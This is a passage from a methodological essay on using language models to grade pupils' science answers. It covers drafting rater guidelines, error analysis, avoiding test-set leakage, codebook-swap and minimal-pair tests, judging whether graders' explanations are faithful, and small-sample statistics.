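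Even a careful codebook leaves room for disagreement. The three judges chose identical sets of labels for only 104 of the 249 runs, and a fourth model decided the other 145. This comparison is strict because a difference over one label counts as disagreement about the whole run. There is evidence that clearer wording helps. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the text classification from 14 political science papers with three human coders and 13 LLMs. When the researchers clarified a codebook that had left too much open, disagreement fell among the people and among the more capable models. People and models tended to disagree about the same texts, so the researchers recommend running several models and using their disagreements to find rules that need work. Raters could test a draft guideline this way before anyone relies on it.

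### From log entry to guideline: unnamed constraints

The ruling that pupils can earn 2 points without naming a constraint comes from the Vanderbilt study. The log entry and the drafts below illustrate how a team could turn it into a guideline.

| Log entry (illustration) | |
|---|---|
| Answer | "No, because neither design follows the rules for the schoolyard." |
| Separate scores | 1 and 2 |
| Why the raters differed | The rubric does not specify whether a pupil must name a constraint |
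| Agreed score | 2 |
| Reason | The rubric asks for an understanding of constraints and does not mention naming them |
| Still open | How vague can an answer be? |

A first draft might stay close to the raters' own words:

> **First draft (illustration).** Give 2 points to a pupil who shows a general understanding of design constraints.

The draft is clear to anyone who took part in the discussion, because they know the raters were discussing only answers that said no and missed the difference in rainfall. The raters had no reason to mention this to each other, so the draft omits it. A literal reader would therefore give 2 points to a pupil who writes, "Yes, because both designs follow the rules," since this answer also shows a general understanding of constraints, even though a "yes" scores 0 under the rubric. The same reader could lower "No, because the rain was different and neither design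 follows the rules" to 2 points, when it deserves 3 for noticing the rainfall.

> **Second draft (illustration).** Use this guideline only if the pupil answers "no" and does not point out that the two tests used different amounts of rain. Give 2 points if the pupil says that the designs break the requirements for the schoolyard. The pupil does not have to name a requirement.

This fixes the scope, but it would lead to the wrong score for a real answer from the study. A pupil answered no because one design had "better cost and worse absorption" and the other had the reverse. The human raters consistently gave this 2 points. A literal reader of the second draft would give it 1, because the pupil describes a trade-off and doesn't claim that either design breaks a requirement. The phrase "break the requirements" follows the rubric closely, but the raters accepted more than that in practice.

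> **Third draft (illustration).** Use this guideline only if the pupil answers "no" and does not point out that the two tests used different amounts of rain. Give 2 points if the pupil's reason refers to what the schoolyard designs had to achieve. The pupil may say that a design breaks the requirements or compare the designs on something like cost, accessibility or absorption. Mentioning "the rules" or "the limits" is enough, even if the pupil does not name a requirement. Give 1 point if the pupil only says that a design is bad or that the designs cannot be compared.

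The raters can now try all three drafts on the same answers, reading each draft as literally as possible. Only the answer about cost and absorption is real.

| Answer | Correct score | First draft | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No, because neither design follows the rules for the schoolyard." | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| "Yes, because both designs follow the rules." | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
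| "No, because the rain was different and neither design follows the rules." | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| No, because one design is better on cost and the other on absorption (paraphrased) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| "No, because neither design is any good." | 1 | Unclear | 1 | 1 |

The correct score in the last row is an assumption, because the log entry doesn't specify how vague an answer can be. Whoever drafts the guideline shouldn't decide this alone, because one person's opinion would then look like an agreed decision. The raters should score a few vague answers separately and discuss any differences in their scores before approving the final line.

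Once they have, the first and last answers in the table make a good pair of scored examples because they differ in little besides the deciding feature. In both, the pupil says no and criticises the two designs without mentioning rain. The reasoning for the first could be: "The pupil writes that neither design 'follows the rules'. Under the guidelines, a pupil need not name a requirement. The pupil earns 2 points." For the last, it could be: "The pupil writes that neither design is 'any good'. This judges the designs without referring to any requirement. The pupil earns 1 point."

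## How can one tell whether the model follows the guidelines?

A grader can give the right score for the wrong reason. Cohn and colleagues (2024) found that when the reasoning in the prompt's examples became too detailed, GPT-4 sometimes treated the word "because" as a sign of scientific reasoning. Pupils who reason well often write "because", so a grader that rewards the word will agree with the raters on many answers. But it will also wrongly give credit for "The arrow is wrong because it looks wrong", which contains no scientific reasoning.

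A grader follows a guideline if its scores depend on the guideline's content. Agreement with the raters doesn't show this. For example, one guideline lets pupils earn 2 points without naming a constraint. A model that already scores leniently will give such answers 2 points whether or not the guideline is in the prompt, so its scores will match the raters' either way.

Whether the model follows the guideline may not matter to a teacher marking one class, since the pupils get the right scores either way. It matters once the raters change their ruling, because a generous model may keep giving 2 points under a stricter guideline. Conversely, a grader may apply a guideline correctly and still differ from the human score because the rater forgot the ruling on that answer.

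### Finding the commonest fault

Most teams start with the grader's errors. Cohn and colleagues call their method active learning, a term from machine learning for training in which a program chooses the examples it wants a person to label. In their version, a researcher chooses the examples:

1. Run the prompt on the validation set.
2. For each criterion, sort the wrong scores into overscoring (the model gave a point and the rater didn't) and underscoring (the reverse).
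3. Read the model's reasoning on these answers and group the errors by cause.
4. Take the fault that caused the most errors, pick one answer that shows it, and add that answer to the prompt with corrected reasoning.
5. Run the validation set again. Stop when no errors remain, when the errors increase, or when too few answers are left to keep the examples balanced.
6. Score the untouched test set.

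The 2024 study went through this loop once for each question. One question asked pupils to find two errors in the diagram of rainfall, where the runoff arrow pointed uphill. GPT-4 overscored the point for noticing this five times for every two times it underscored it. More than half of the overscoring came from giving the point to pupils who wrote that "the arrows" should change direction, although only the runoff arrow was wrong. The researchers added one of these answers to the prompt and explained why it didn't earn the point.

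Reading the reasoning made a narrow fix possible. Someone who saw only the 5:2 ratio might have told GPT-4 to be stricter in general, which would probably have made the underscoring worse.

Even so, the repair didn't improve the model's grading of this point on the test set. Quadratic weighted kappa fell from 0.84 to 0.75 and accuracy from 92% to 89%, although agreement on the question's total score rose. The researchers blame overfitting. The test set had at most 54 answers, so the fall in accuracy amounts to about two pupils and could also be chance. The researchers had added four examples for the whole question, so we can't tell whether the runoff example did any harm.

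A clearer case of damage involved pupils who praised the diagram's faulty absorption arrow. GPT-4 gave several of them a point that the raters had decided to withhold. When the researchers tried to correct this, GPT-4 began to misjudge answers it had previously scored correctly.

*RubricWorld* (2026) describes a method for editing rubrics automatically. The method grades the same answers before and after each edit, and counts the errors the edit corrects separately from the errors it introduces. It then uses a separate set of answers to decide whether to keep the edit. If a grader grades 27 answers correctly before an edit and 29 after it, the edit may have corrected two errors and introduced none, or corrected seven and introduced five. The totals are the same in both cases, but the second edit is much riskier.

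### Rewording the criteria

A team can also reword the criteria instead of adding examples. *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well chatbots answer 450 questions about digital privacy, safety and security. Experts wrote factual criteria for each question, such as whether a response confirms that governments can block a certain privacy tool. Delivery criteria, such as tone and relevance, applied to every question. Gemini 2.5 Pro marked each criterion as met or unmet.

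The researchers asked the model for a short explanation of each mark. Where its reading of a delivery criterion differed from theirs, they rewrote that criterion's description. They repeated this on random subsets of the questions until the correlation between the model's scores and the experts' stopped rising. The final correlation was 0.85 overall, 0.96 on the factual criteria and 0.78 on the delivery criteria. The gap is expected, since people also find it harder to agree on tone than on whether a fact is present. The researchers acknowledge that they may have been inconsistent too.

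These are good figures, but a grader that always gave one point too few could still have a perfect correlation. The researchers also used the correlation to decide when to stop revising, and they don't mention keeping any scored responses aside for a final check. Without such a check, the figures are probably a little too high.

Rewording is meant to explain the raters' rule more clearly, but after several rounds of reading the model's explanations, a team can easily adopt the model's rule instead. Raters can guard against this by rescoring a few old answers with the new wording and checking that their scores haven't changed.

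### Keeping discussed answers out of the test set

Data leakage occurs when the prompt contains information from the test set. The obvious case is a scored example that also appears in the test set, where the model only has to copy the score. A guideline can leak information too, since it is bound to fit the answers whose scoring it was written to settle. The Vanderbilt researchers therefore kept the discussed answers out of their test set.

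Removing the discussed answers makes the test set slightly easier than average, though, because raters discuss the answers they disagree about. To avoid this, both raters can score the test set separately and settle their differences only after the prompt is final. This keeps hard cases in the test set without using them to write the guidelines.

Examples in the prompt may also duplicate answers in the test set. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, studied how models label political texts. Before drawing prompt examples from a collection of reports on violence, they removed 48 reports that also appeared in the test set. This is harder with schoolwork, because many pupils independently write something like "Yes, because it costs less." Removing every repeated answer would leave a test set of unusual ones. It seems better to report the grader's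 results with and without the repeats.

A team that revises the prompt after reading the test errors needs new answers for the next test, because the old ones have influenced the prompt.

### Changing the codebook and watching the labels

To detect when a grader gives the right score for the wrong reason, researchers change the instructions and check whether the output changes as it should. Error analysis can't reveal these cases because it starts from wrong scores.

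*Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) proposes four tests that don't need human-scored texts. The paper used political material, but the tests adapt easily to grading.

| Test | What the researcher does | Version for the Engineering Task (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid labels | Checks that the model uses only labels from the codebook | Is every score a whole number from 0 to 4? |
| Recall of definitions | Pastes in a definition from the codebook and asks for its label | Does the rubric's own description of a 3 get a 3? |
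| Recall of examples | Pastes in an example from the codebook and asks for its label | Does a scored example get its stated score? |
| Order | Reverses or shuffles the categories | Do the scores stay the same when the guidelines are in a different order? |

Halterman and Keith tried the tests on four small open models, using a codebook for political violence in Pakistan. Three of the models did well on the first three tests, but all four changed some of their labels when the order changed. Failing the recall tests is a good reason to choose another model, but passing them doesn't prove much, because a model can look up a definition without applying it to a new text.

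The order test can reveal a problem that accuracy doesn't show. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models a detailed codebook for classifying political events. Reversing the order of its entries changed 21.2% of the labels, yet average accuracy only moved from 61.9% to 62.5%. A similar effect in a classroom would mean that reordering the rubric changed the scores of about one pupil in five.

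Halterman and Keith also tested whether models follow exceptions. They added a note to the codebook that a category doesn't apply if the document discusses an elephant, and they added a sentence about elephants to some documents. They made the exception absurd so that no model could have learned it anywhere else. A model should reject the category only when both additions are present. To pass, it had to answer correctly in all four combinations of original and altered codebook and document. The two models they tested did poorly.

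Mishra and colleagues went further and gave every definition the wrong name. Suppose the codebook's definition of a riot now appears under the label "assassination". A model that follows the codebook should label a street battle between two crowds "assassination", and one that relies on the ordinary meaning of the words will answer "riot". The researchers made ten such rearrangements and tested each on 1,000 documents from three collections. These are the results for Mistral-7B, a small open model:

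| Documents | Label matches the reassigned definition | Original label | Another valid label | Invalid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests (8 labels) | 10.8% | 55.8% | 32.4% | 1.1% |
| Violence in Pakistan (12 labels) | 12.9% | 20.9% | 65.3% | 0.9% |
| Party manifestos (49 labels) | 3.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% | 8.6% |

Mistral did no better than guessing on the protest reports, since a model choosing among eight labels at random would match the reassigned definition 12.5% of the time. Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model, matched the reassigned definition on about a quarter of the protest and violence reports, but on none of the manifesto sentences. It still favoured the original labels in all three collections.

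The researchers then fine-tuned Mistral and a small Llama model, training them further on texts that people had labelled. Both models did better with the normal codebook on all three collections. With the rearranged codebook, agreement with the original labels rose by 5 to 29 percentage points, while agreement with the reassigned definitions rose reliably in only one of six cases, by 2 points. Better scores with the normal codebook therefore did not mean that the models were following the definitions more closely.

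Swapping names is a harsher test than grading normally involves, because "riot" has a much stronger meaning of its own than "2 points" does. People might also struggle with a codebook that calls riots assassinations, but He and colleagues, who ran a similar test, didn't compare their models with human coders.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested a task closer to grading. They had a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, judge whether medical responses met a criterion. When they replaced a response that met the criterion with one that violated it, the verdict changed as it should in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When they kept the response and reversed the criterion, the verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for one set of responses and 32.2% for another.

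Some of these failures may come from flaws in the test. Another small model wrote the reversed criteria, and they aren't always true opposites of the originals. For example, a response that never mentions aspirin fails both "recommends aspirin" and "advises against aspirin", so the judge would be right not to change its verdict. But this probably doesn't explain most of the failures.

These results all come from open models far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the failure rates are a poor guide to how a current grader would behave. The tests are still useful because anyone can repeat them on the model they plan to use.

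### Building a minimal pair

A minimal pair is two answers that differ only in the feature a guideline names. In an example from He and colleagues, the codebook classifies an activist's announcement of a hunger strike as a threat, carrying it out as a protest, and ending it after negotiations as yielding. The sentences describing these acts can otherwise be almost identical.

For example, one ruling for the Engineering Task is that an answer must identify the difference in rainfall to earn 3 points. The answers here are invented.

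1. Start with an answer whose score is not in doubt: "No, because it rained more in the second test." It earns 3.
2. Make the smallest edit that removes the deciding feature. Changing "more" to "a lot" is tiny, but a generous rater could still think that the pupil was comparing the tests. "No, because it rained a lot in both tests" changes more words and leaves no doubt. It should score below 3.
3. Make a control version with a change that shouldn't matter: "No, becuase it raned more in the secund test." It should still earn 3.
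4. Ask two raters to score all the versions separately, without telling them what the edits were for. Discard any set that they don't score as intended.

A language model can draft the edits. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model to make one criterion fail, keep all the others satisfied, and make no other changes. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses a similar prompt to rewrite pupils' summaries so that they would earn a different score while staying close to the originals.

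People still have to check the results. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), a model edited research papers to make their reasoning unsound. Human checkers found that 90.2% of the edits succeeded and 79.4% were minimal. Without that check, the roughly one in ten edits that left the reasoning sound would have counted as the automatic reviewer's errors.

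Each version should go in a separate prompt, because the difference is too obvious when the two answers are side by side. The grader should get credit for a pair only if it scores both answers correctly. Otherwise, a grader that gives every answer 3 points would get credit for half of them.

A correct pair shows that the score depends on the feature, but not that the guideline is responsible, since the model may already understand fair tests. To find out, the raters also have to reverse the guideline and see whether the scores change. The ruling on unnamed constraints suits this check because the rubric doesn't say whether pupils must name a constraint. In this illustration, the reversed guideline is used only for the check.

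| Answer | Real guideline: the pupil need not name a constraint | Reversed guideline: the pupil must name a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| "No, because neither design keeps to the rules." | 2 | 1 |
| "No, because neither design keeps to the budget." | 2 | 2 |

A habitually generous grader gives 2 points in all four cells, and a habitually strict one gives the first answer 1 point under both guidelines. Only a grader that follows the guideline changes the first answer's score when the guideline changes. A test that uses only the real guideline can't distinguish a generous grader from one that follows the guideline.

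Any scored examples in the prompt also need to match the reversed guideline. Mishra and colleagues gave their models labelled examples similar to each new text. When every definition had a new label but the examples kept their old ones, Mistral's F1 under the new definitions was about 0.02. Relabelling the examples to match raised it to between 0.49 and 0.70. A grader that fails the reversed test with the old examples may be following the examples rather than the guideline.

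### What an explanation can prove

An explanation that contradicts a guideline is good evidence of a fault. For example, if the guidelines say that order doesn't matter, but the grader writes that a pupil lost a point for listing the three rules in the wrong order, the prompt needs fixing. An explanation that cites a guideline correctly is much weaker evidence that the model follows it, because the model might have given the same score without the guideline.

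Even when a model and a person reach the same verdict, their reasons often differ. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with clinicians on whether medical advice left out something important. In 8,725 cases, both called the advice incomplete. They fully agreed on what was missing in only 24.6% of these, and in 30.2% they raised entirely different concerns. Another language model sorted the cases, so the percentages are approximate, but the gap is too large to dismiss. In one case about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge flagged missing advice on when to stop and seek care.

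A judge's reasoning can also be right when its score is wrong. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes LLM judges that identified the key mistake in a student's mathematical solution and still gave too many points. In such cases, the prompt needs to state how many points to deduct for the mistake, since correcting the judge's mathematics wouldn't help.

Checking whether the model's explanation resembles a rater's doesn't help much either, because two people can discuss the same strengths and weaknesses in the same words and still weigh them differently. In *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, Hua, Jiao and Song (2025) measured how similar the models' explanations were to a rater's for 30 pieces of writing by students of Chinese. For several models, the explanations were on average more similar to the rater's when the scores differed by a point than when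 they matched.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) warns that LLM judges can produce persuasive explanations that cite features which played no part in the decision. It proposes changing something that shouldn't matter and checking whether the decision or the explanation changes. For example, a team could add a note that the pupil is top of the class. If the score rises and the explanation now praises the pupil's "clear grasp of fair testing", the note raised the score and the explanation gave a false reason.

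Explanations are more useful when someone can check them against the answer. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses a second model to check whether each explanation supports its verdict. If the verdict is that a criterion is met, it passes only if the explanation supports every required part. For 4 points on the Engineering Task, the explanation would have to cover both the rainfall and the unfair comparison. This check catches careless scoring, but a model could still make up a consistent explanation after choosing the score.

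In *AutoSCORE*, Wang, Ding and colleagues have one model list the relevant parts of an answer before another assigns the score. In their example, a pupil suggests two improvements to an experiment on stretching plastic: stating the type of plastic and stating the weight on each clamp. The list contains only the weight, and the pupil gets 2 points out of 3. A teacher who thinks the type of plastic should count can see from the list why the pupil lost a point. But the list doesn't prove how the second model reached its score, because that model also receives the original answer.

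### What a small test set can show

Suppose a grader matches the raters on 29 of 32 test answers, or 91%. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives a range from 81% to 101%, but agreement can't exceed 100%. Wilson's formula, which works better for small samples, gives 76% to 97%. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a UK AI Security Institute guide to assessing automatic graders, warns that standard intervals often understate the uncertainty when data are limited.

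A team can use bootstrapping to estimate the uncertainty in quadratic weighted kappa. They draw 32 answers at random from the test set, allowing repeats and keeping each answer's two scores together, and calculate kappa. After doing this a few thousand times, they report the range containing the middle 95% of the results. To compare two prompts, they should use the same draws for both, so that an unusually easy draw helps both equally.

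Such intervals can change the conclusion. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), several models seemed to reach fair agreement with a legal expert on 30 documents, but the bootstrapped intervals showed that the agreement figures weren't reliable. Bootstrapping can only reuse the answers in the sample, though, so if no pupil in the test set wrote a vague answer about constraints, resampling won't show how the grader handles one.

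The direction of the errors matters too. Dubois and colleagues recommend a statistical model that separates random disagreement from a consistent tendency to score higher or lower than people. Three errors in 32 answers are too few for that statistical model, but a team can still report how many scores were too high and how many too low.

The uncertainty is greatest for a single guideline. If three test answers involve a ruling and the grader gets all three right, that is weak evidence, because a grader that was right only half the time would do that one time in eight. Minimal pairs help because a team can write as many as it needs. If a grader gets 20 out of 20 right, its failure rate on pairs of that kind is probably below 14%. The 20 pairs should come from 20 different answers, since 20 variations on one sentence about rain mostly repeat the same test.

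## Do the guidelines bring the model's scores closer to the raters'?

The guidelines probably bring the model's scores a little closer to the raters', but nobody has measured the effect properly. The model's scores usually match the raters' better when the prompt contains the raters' rulings than when it contains only a rubric. But the prompts with rulings also contain scored examples, reasoning and corrections of the model's mistakes, any of which could explain the improvement.

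### What each part of the prompt added in 2024

Cohn and colleagues (2024) tried four prompts on their three questions about the rainfall diagram. The first contained only the rubric. The second added four or five scored examples without explanations. The third added explanations of those scores, including the scores of answers the raters had disagreed about. The fourth added the corrected examples from their error analysis. None of the prompts listed guidelines, so the examples were GPT-4's only source for the raters' rulings.

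| QWK on the question's total score | Rubric only | With scored examples | With reasoning | With error correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the arrow sizes mean (1 point) | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Two things the diagram does well (4 points) | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Two errors in the diagram (4 points) | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

The model's agreement with the raters ended higher than it started on all three questions. The reasoning column is the most informative because it adds only explanations to the examples in the previous column. Explanations helped a lot on the second question, the one that took the raters three rounds to agree on, and hurt on the other two. Explanations plausibly help most where there is most to explain, but three questions are too few to establish that.

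An earlier experiment also found that reasoning doesn't always help. Lee, Latif and colleagues (2023), in *Applying Large Language Models and Chain-of-Thought for Automatic Scoring*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 1,650 answers to six science tasks. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made no significant difference when the prompt lacked the question and the rubric. When the prompt included both, accuracy rose by about 13% without scored examples and about 4% with them.

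The Vanderbilt totals don't show that two of the nine separately scored criteria ended with a lower QWK than under the rubric alone. Six ended higher and one ended level. QWK on the point for noticing the uphill runoff arrow fell from 0.77 to 0.75 after the error correction, and QWK on scientific reasoning about the direction of the arrows fell from 0.47 to 0.30.

The second loss was a large fall in QWK, but accuracy was 92% with both the rubric alone and the final prompt. The published figures fit a test set of 53 pupils, only two of whom had earned the point. With the rubric alone, GPT-4 would have given the point to both of them and to four others. With the final prompt, it would have given it to one of them and to three others. Both prompts would therefore have made four mistakes, and the whole fall in QWK comes from one fewer point wrongly given and one more wrongly withheld, which is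 too small a change to tell us much about the prompt.

### The results with guidelines

Cohn and colleagues compared the full *CoTAL* prompt, which included the list of guidelines, with a plain prompt that had no scored examples, reasoning or error correction.

| Plain prompt → full prompt | Rules Task | Debugging Task | Engineering Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test pupils | 32 | 33 | 32 |
| Mean QWK across separate points | 0.826 → 0.916 | 0.567 → 0.706 | One score only |
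| QWK on the total score | 0.930 → 0.968 | 0.561 → 0.779 | 0.970 → 0.965 |
| Wrong scores, not counting totals | 13 → 8 of 288 | 21 → 16 of 165 | 4 → 2 of 32 |

The Debugging Task improved most, even though error correction was left out because it would have made the prompt too long for GPT-4. The gain must therefore come from the guidelines, the examples and their reasoning. GPT-4 still agreed poorly with the raters on one of the five errors in the code, a block that came too late in the program, although QWK on that point rose substantially, from 0.178 to 0.404.

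On the Rules Task, only one of the nine points got worse, from 0.875 to 0.813. In a group of 32 pupils, that drop is about one extra mistake.

On the Engineering Task, QWK fell even though GPT-4 made fewer errors. Its wrong scores dropped from four to two, but one of the two was off by more than a point, which QWK penalises heavily. Cohn and colleagues credit the better accuracy to the error correction, not the guidelines. GPT-4 had failed to connect phrases such as "accessible squares" with the rubric's constraints, and it improved after they added an answer that showed the connection.

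Over the three tasks, GPT-4 matched the human raters on 94.7% of 550 scores, with 29 errors. The 550 scores include every separate point and every total for the 97 test answers. The errors listed task by task add up to more than 29, with 8 points and 10 totals wrong on the Rules Task alone. Without the totals, there are 26 errors in 485 scores, or 94.6% correct, so the published figure is about right for individual points.

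By the same count, though, the plain prompt was already correct on 92.2%. The full prompt reduced the errors from 38 to 26, or by about a third. That improvement is useful, but smaller than a reader might assume from "94.7% agreement" alone.

Pupils care more about their totals, and these were less accurate. On the Rules Task, GPT-4 gave the correct total to 15 of 32 pupils with the plain prompt and to 22 with the full one. Much of that improvement came from fewer addition errors. GPT-4 added up its own points wrongly and gave a total that was one too low to seven pupils with the plain prompt and to two with the full one. Adding the points in a spreadsheet would have fixed all of these errors without any guidelines.

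### Two rulings that GPT-4 broke

GPT-4 gave 3 points to the pupil who suggested checking "other amounts of rainfall", although the research team had ruled this out in both the rubric and the guidelines.

GPT-4 was too strict with the pupil who said that one design was better on cost and the other on absorption. It wrote that the pupil understood the trade-off, but didn't award 2 points because the pupil hadn't mentioned the constraints "by name", which the prompt didn't require. During error correction, the researchers had added reasoning to show that a trade-off between cost, absorption and runoff earns 2 points.

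These two cases could be the two errors left on the test set. The second is off by one point. If the first answer deserved 1 point, its score is off by two, and errors of these sizes fit the change in QWK. If these are the two remaining errors, every remaining error on the Engineering Task concerned an issue the raters had already settled.

A case from the Rules Task suggests that rewriting the guidelines has limits. A pupil set absorption to the absorption limit. GPT-4 withheld the point and wrote that this was incorrect because the pupil should have used "either rainfall or absorption limit". It restated the rule accurately but contradicted it in the same sentence, an error that clearer wording can't do much to prevent.

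The model broke two rulings, but its failure rate can't be calculated because the researchers didn't count how many test answers each ruling applied to. Cohn and colleagues report that in their later work, models with built-in reasoning followed the prompt's constraints more closely, though the process still required several rounds of rater calibration and prompt revision.

### What the comparison leaves out

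The Vanderbilt team did not run the full prompt without its guidelines, so the gains in *CoTAL* could come entirely from the scored examples. Scored examples can have an effect this large on their own. In *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026), removing three scored examples from a prompt for Llama 4 lowered QWK on one set of essays from 0.663 to 0.503.

The missing experiment is a simple comparison in which a team would score the same answers using the finished prompt with and without the list of guidelines, keeping the same examples. They would also have to remove any mention of the guidelines from the examples' reasoning, because otherwise the prompt without the list would still contain the rulings.

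The team would need many more than 32 answers to tell whether a prompt improves scoring. If a prompt corrects two scores and introduces no errors, as may have happened on the Engineering Task, a sign test gives a p-value of 0.5, so chance could easily explain the result. Even with no new errors, the prompt would have to correct six scores to reach the usual 5% threshold. A guideline that matters for one answer in 50 would need a test set of about 300, unless the team selected answers to which the guideline applies.

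Another limitation is that the reference scores come from the two raters who made the rulings. The comparison can show whether GPT-4 learned to score like them, the kind of match a teacher with her own rulings would want, but not whether other teachers would accept the scores.

### Newer models and smaller gains

The Vanderbilt group later built Inquizzitor, a chatbot that scores pupils' answers and discusses the results with them. In *A Theory of Adaptive Scaffolding for LLM-Based Pedagogical Agents*, Cohn, Rayala and colleagues (2025) tested its scoring with OpenAI's GPT-4o on revised versions of the same three tasks, with 50 test answers per task. One author scored the answers that the raters hadn't scored together, and a second checked every score, so the reference scores are more trustworthy than those for *CoTAL*.

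The researchers again built up the prompt in four stages. With two scored examples and their reasoning, QWK rose from 0.913 to 0.960 on the Rules Task and from 0.923 to 0.961 on the Debugging Task. They then looked for patterns in the errors on 20 validation answers, found none, and left those prompts unchanged.

The Engineering Task was the only one that reached the last stage, in which the researchers could add guidelines, clarify the rubric or add examples:

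| Engineering Task, GPT-4o | Plain prompt | With two examples | With reasoning | With error correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QWK | 0.897 | 0.807 | 0.849 | 0.906 |
| Correct scores out of 50 | 41 | 39 | 39 | 43 |

It isn't surprising that the two examples didn't help, since one had full marks and the other had none, while 60% of pupils had earned partial credit. The last stage recovered the loss, but the finished prompt agreed with the raters on only two more pupils than the plain one, and the confidence intervals for QWK extend about 0.10 either way. Cohn and colleagues attribute the recovery to clearer rubric wording and an extra example, so it isn't evidence that guidelines help either.

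The plain prompt's results may matter more. On the Debugging Task, GPT-4 with a plain prompt had a QWK of 0.561 on the total score, and GPT-4o had 0.923. The questions, rubrics and pupils also changed, so the increase can't all be attributed to the model. Still, guidelines have less room to improve agreement with the raters when a rubric alone already produces agreement this high.

*LLM Raters of Writing and Reasoning*, a study presented at the American Educational Research Association's meeting in April 2026, reports a much larger difference. GPT-4o used a rubric and calibrated examples to score pupils' written evaluations of scientific evidence, with repeated scoring to check consistency. Its kappa with human raters was between 0.731 and 0.754 in three batches. When the researchers took the context out of the prompt and stopped supervising the scoring, kappa fell to −0.051, slightly worse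 than chance.

This shows that a grading prompt can fail completely without context and supervision, but the researchers removed both at once, so we can't separate their effects. The drop to zero also suggests that GPT-4o lost more than a few rulings on hard cases, because a grader that lacked only those would still get the easy answers right.

### Taking the guidelines out

No published study seems to have removed only the raters' rulings from a grading prompt. The closest study is an experiment at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, where two people had independently graded each of 570 students' answers to a programming exam. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, gave the models a rubric, a reference solution, grading guidelines and a breakdown of the points, then removed one part at a time.

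Removing the guidelines left the average error of Google's Gemini Flash-Lite at 3.34 points out of 35. The error of the stronger Gemini 3 Flash, tested on the first 100 students, rose from 1.23 to 1.60, but the confidence intervals overlapped. Removing the reference solution raised Flash-Lite's error by about 0.8 points. An exam's grading guidelines needn't contain rulings on disputed answers, so this experiment doesn't quite test whether writing down raters' agreed decisions brings a model's scores closer to theirs.

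When the researchers added a sentence forbidding partial credit for work that doesn't run and a line telling the model to be harsh, two of the three open models they tested gave almost every student zero, so the models weren't simply ignoring their instructions. It seems more likely that the guidelines made little difference because the rubric, solution and breakdown already covered the same points.

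*Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring* (Borcard, Calek and colleagues, 2026) is a hospital study from Zurich in which 17 models calculated a score that doctors use to predict a patient's risk of death. The score adds up points for the patient's age and illnesses. Three clinicians first reviewed 100 real cases together as a pilot, settled their differences and wrote down their rules as guidelines. They then scored 200 patients separately and agreed on a final score for each.

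The guidelines helped most of the open models and made less difference to the commercial ones. These are the results for the best of each:

| Exact matches with the clinicians' agreed score | Without guidelines | With guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (open), all 200 patients | 144 | 157 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, the 50 most seriously ill | 18 | 28 |
| GPT-5 (commercial), all 200 patients | 149 | 139 |
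| GPT-5, the 50 most seriously ill | 23 | 17 |

The overall gain for GPT-OSS-120B wasn't statistically significant. GPT-5's loss appears to come at least partly from real errors. The clinicians reviewed every mismatch against the official definitions, and the number of cases in which they judged GPT-5 to be wrong rose from 22 to 37. However, they knew which score came from the model, which may have made them judge it more harshly.

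Even this study doesn't isolate the effect of the rulings, because the prompt without guidelines also lacked the scoring criteria. The models had to remember how the index works. In grading terms, Borcard and colleagues compared a rubric plus guidelines with neither. For a classroom rubric that no model has seen, that comparison would almost certainly favour the guidelines by a wide margin.

GPT-5 could manage without the criteria because the index is famous. This may also be why the guidelines hindered it, particularly as the researchers hadn't specified which of the index's several versions they meant. *Learning to Grade Efficiently* (2026) reports a similar result for IELTS, a widely used English test, where removing the detailed official criteria from one essay-scoring prompt raised QWK from 0.485 to 0.566. Models have presumably been trained on a great deal of text about both IELTS and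 the index. Written rulings should be more useful for decisions that could not have been in that text, such as two Tennessee raters' decision to accept unnamed constraints.

### Replacing vague rules with better ones

*Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) compared two sets of written rules, instead of removing one set, for classifying how language models behave when a user pushes them. Six models applied the study's codebook to 198 transcripts that hadn't supplied any of its examples, and their kappa with the author's own labels was between 0.84 and 0.91. With rules written before the codebook, the same models' kappa on those transcripts was between 0.68 and 0.81.

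That's good evidence that a better codebook brings models' scores closer to its author's. But the codebook differed from the earlier rules in many ways, so we can't attribute the gain to any particular ruling.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* includes a similar comparison with three human coders, all doctoral students. When the researchers clarified their vague codebook, agreement among the coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64 on a scale that works like kappa. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the coders, and several reached between 0.54 and 0.64. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, agreed with them less.

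Some of the models' improvement must come from the students' labels becoming more consistent. When three people hardly agree with each other, no model can agree well with all of them. Once the students agreed more, a model could have scored better without changing any of its own labels. A team that rewrites its guidelines and then rescores the test set has the same problem, so it should also compare the model's old scores with the new human scores.

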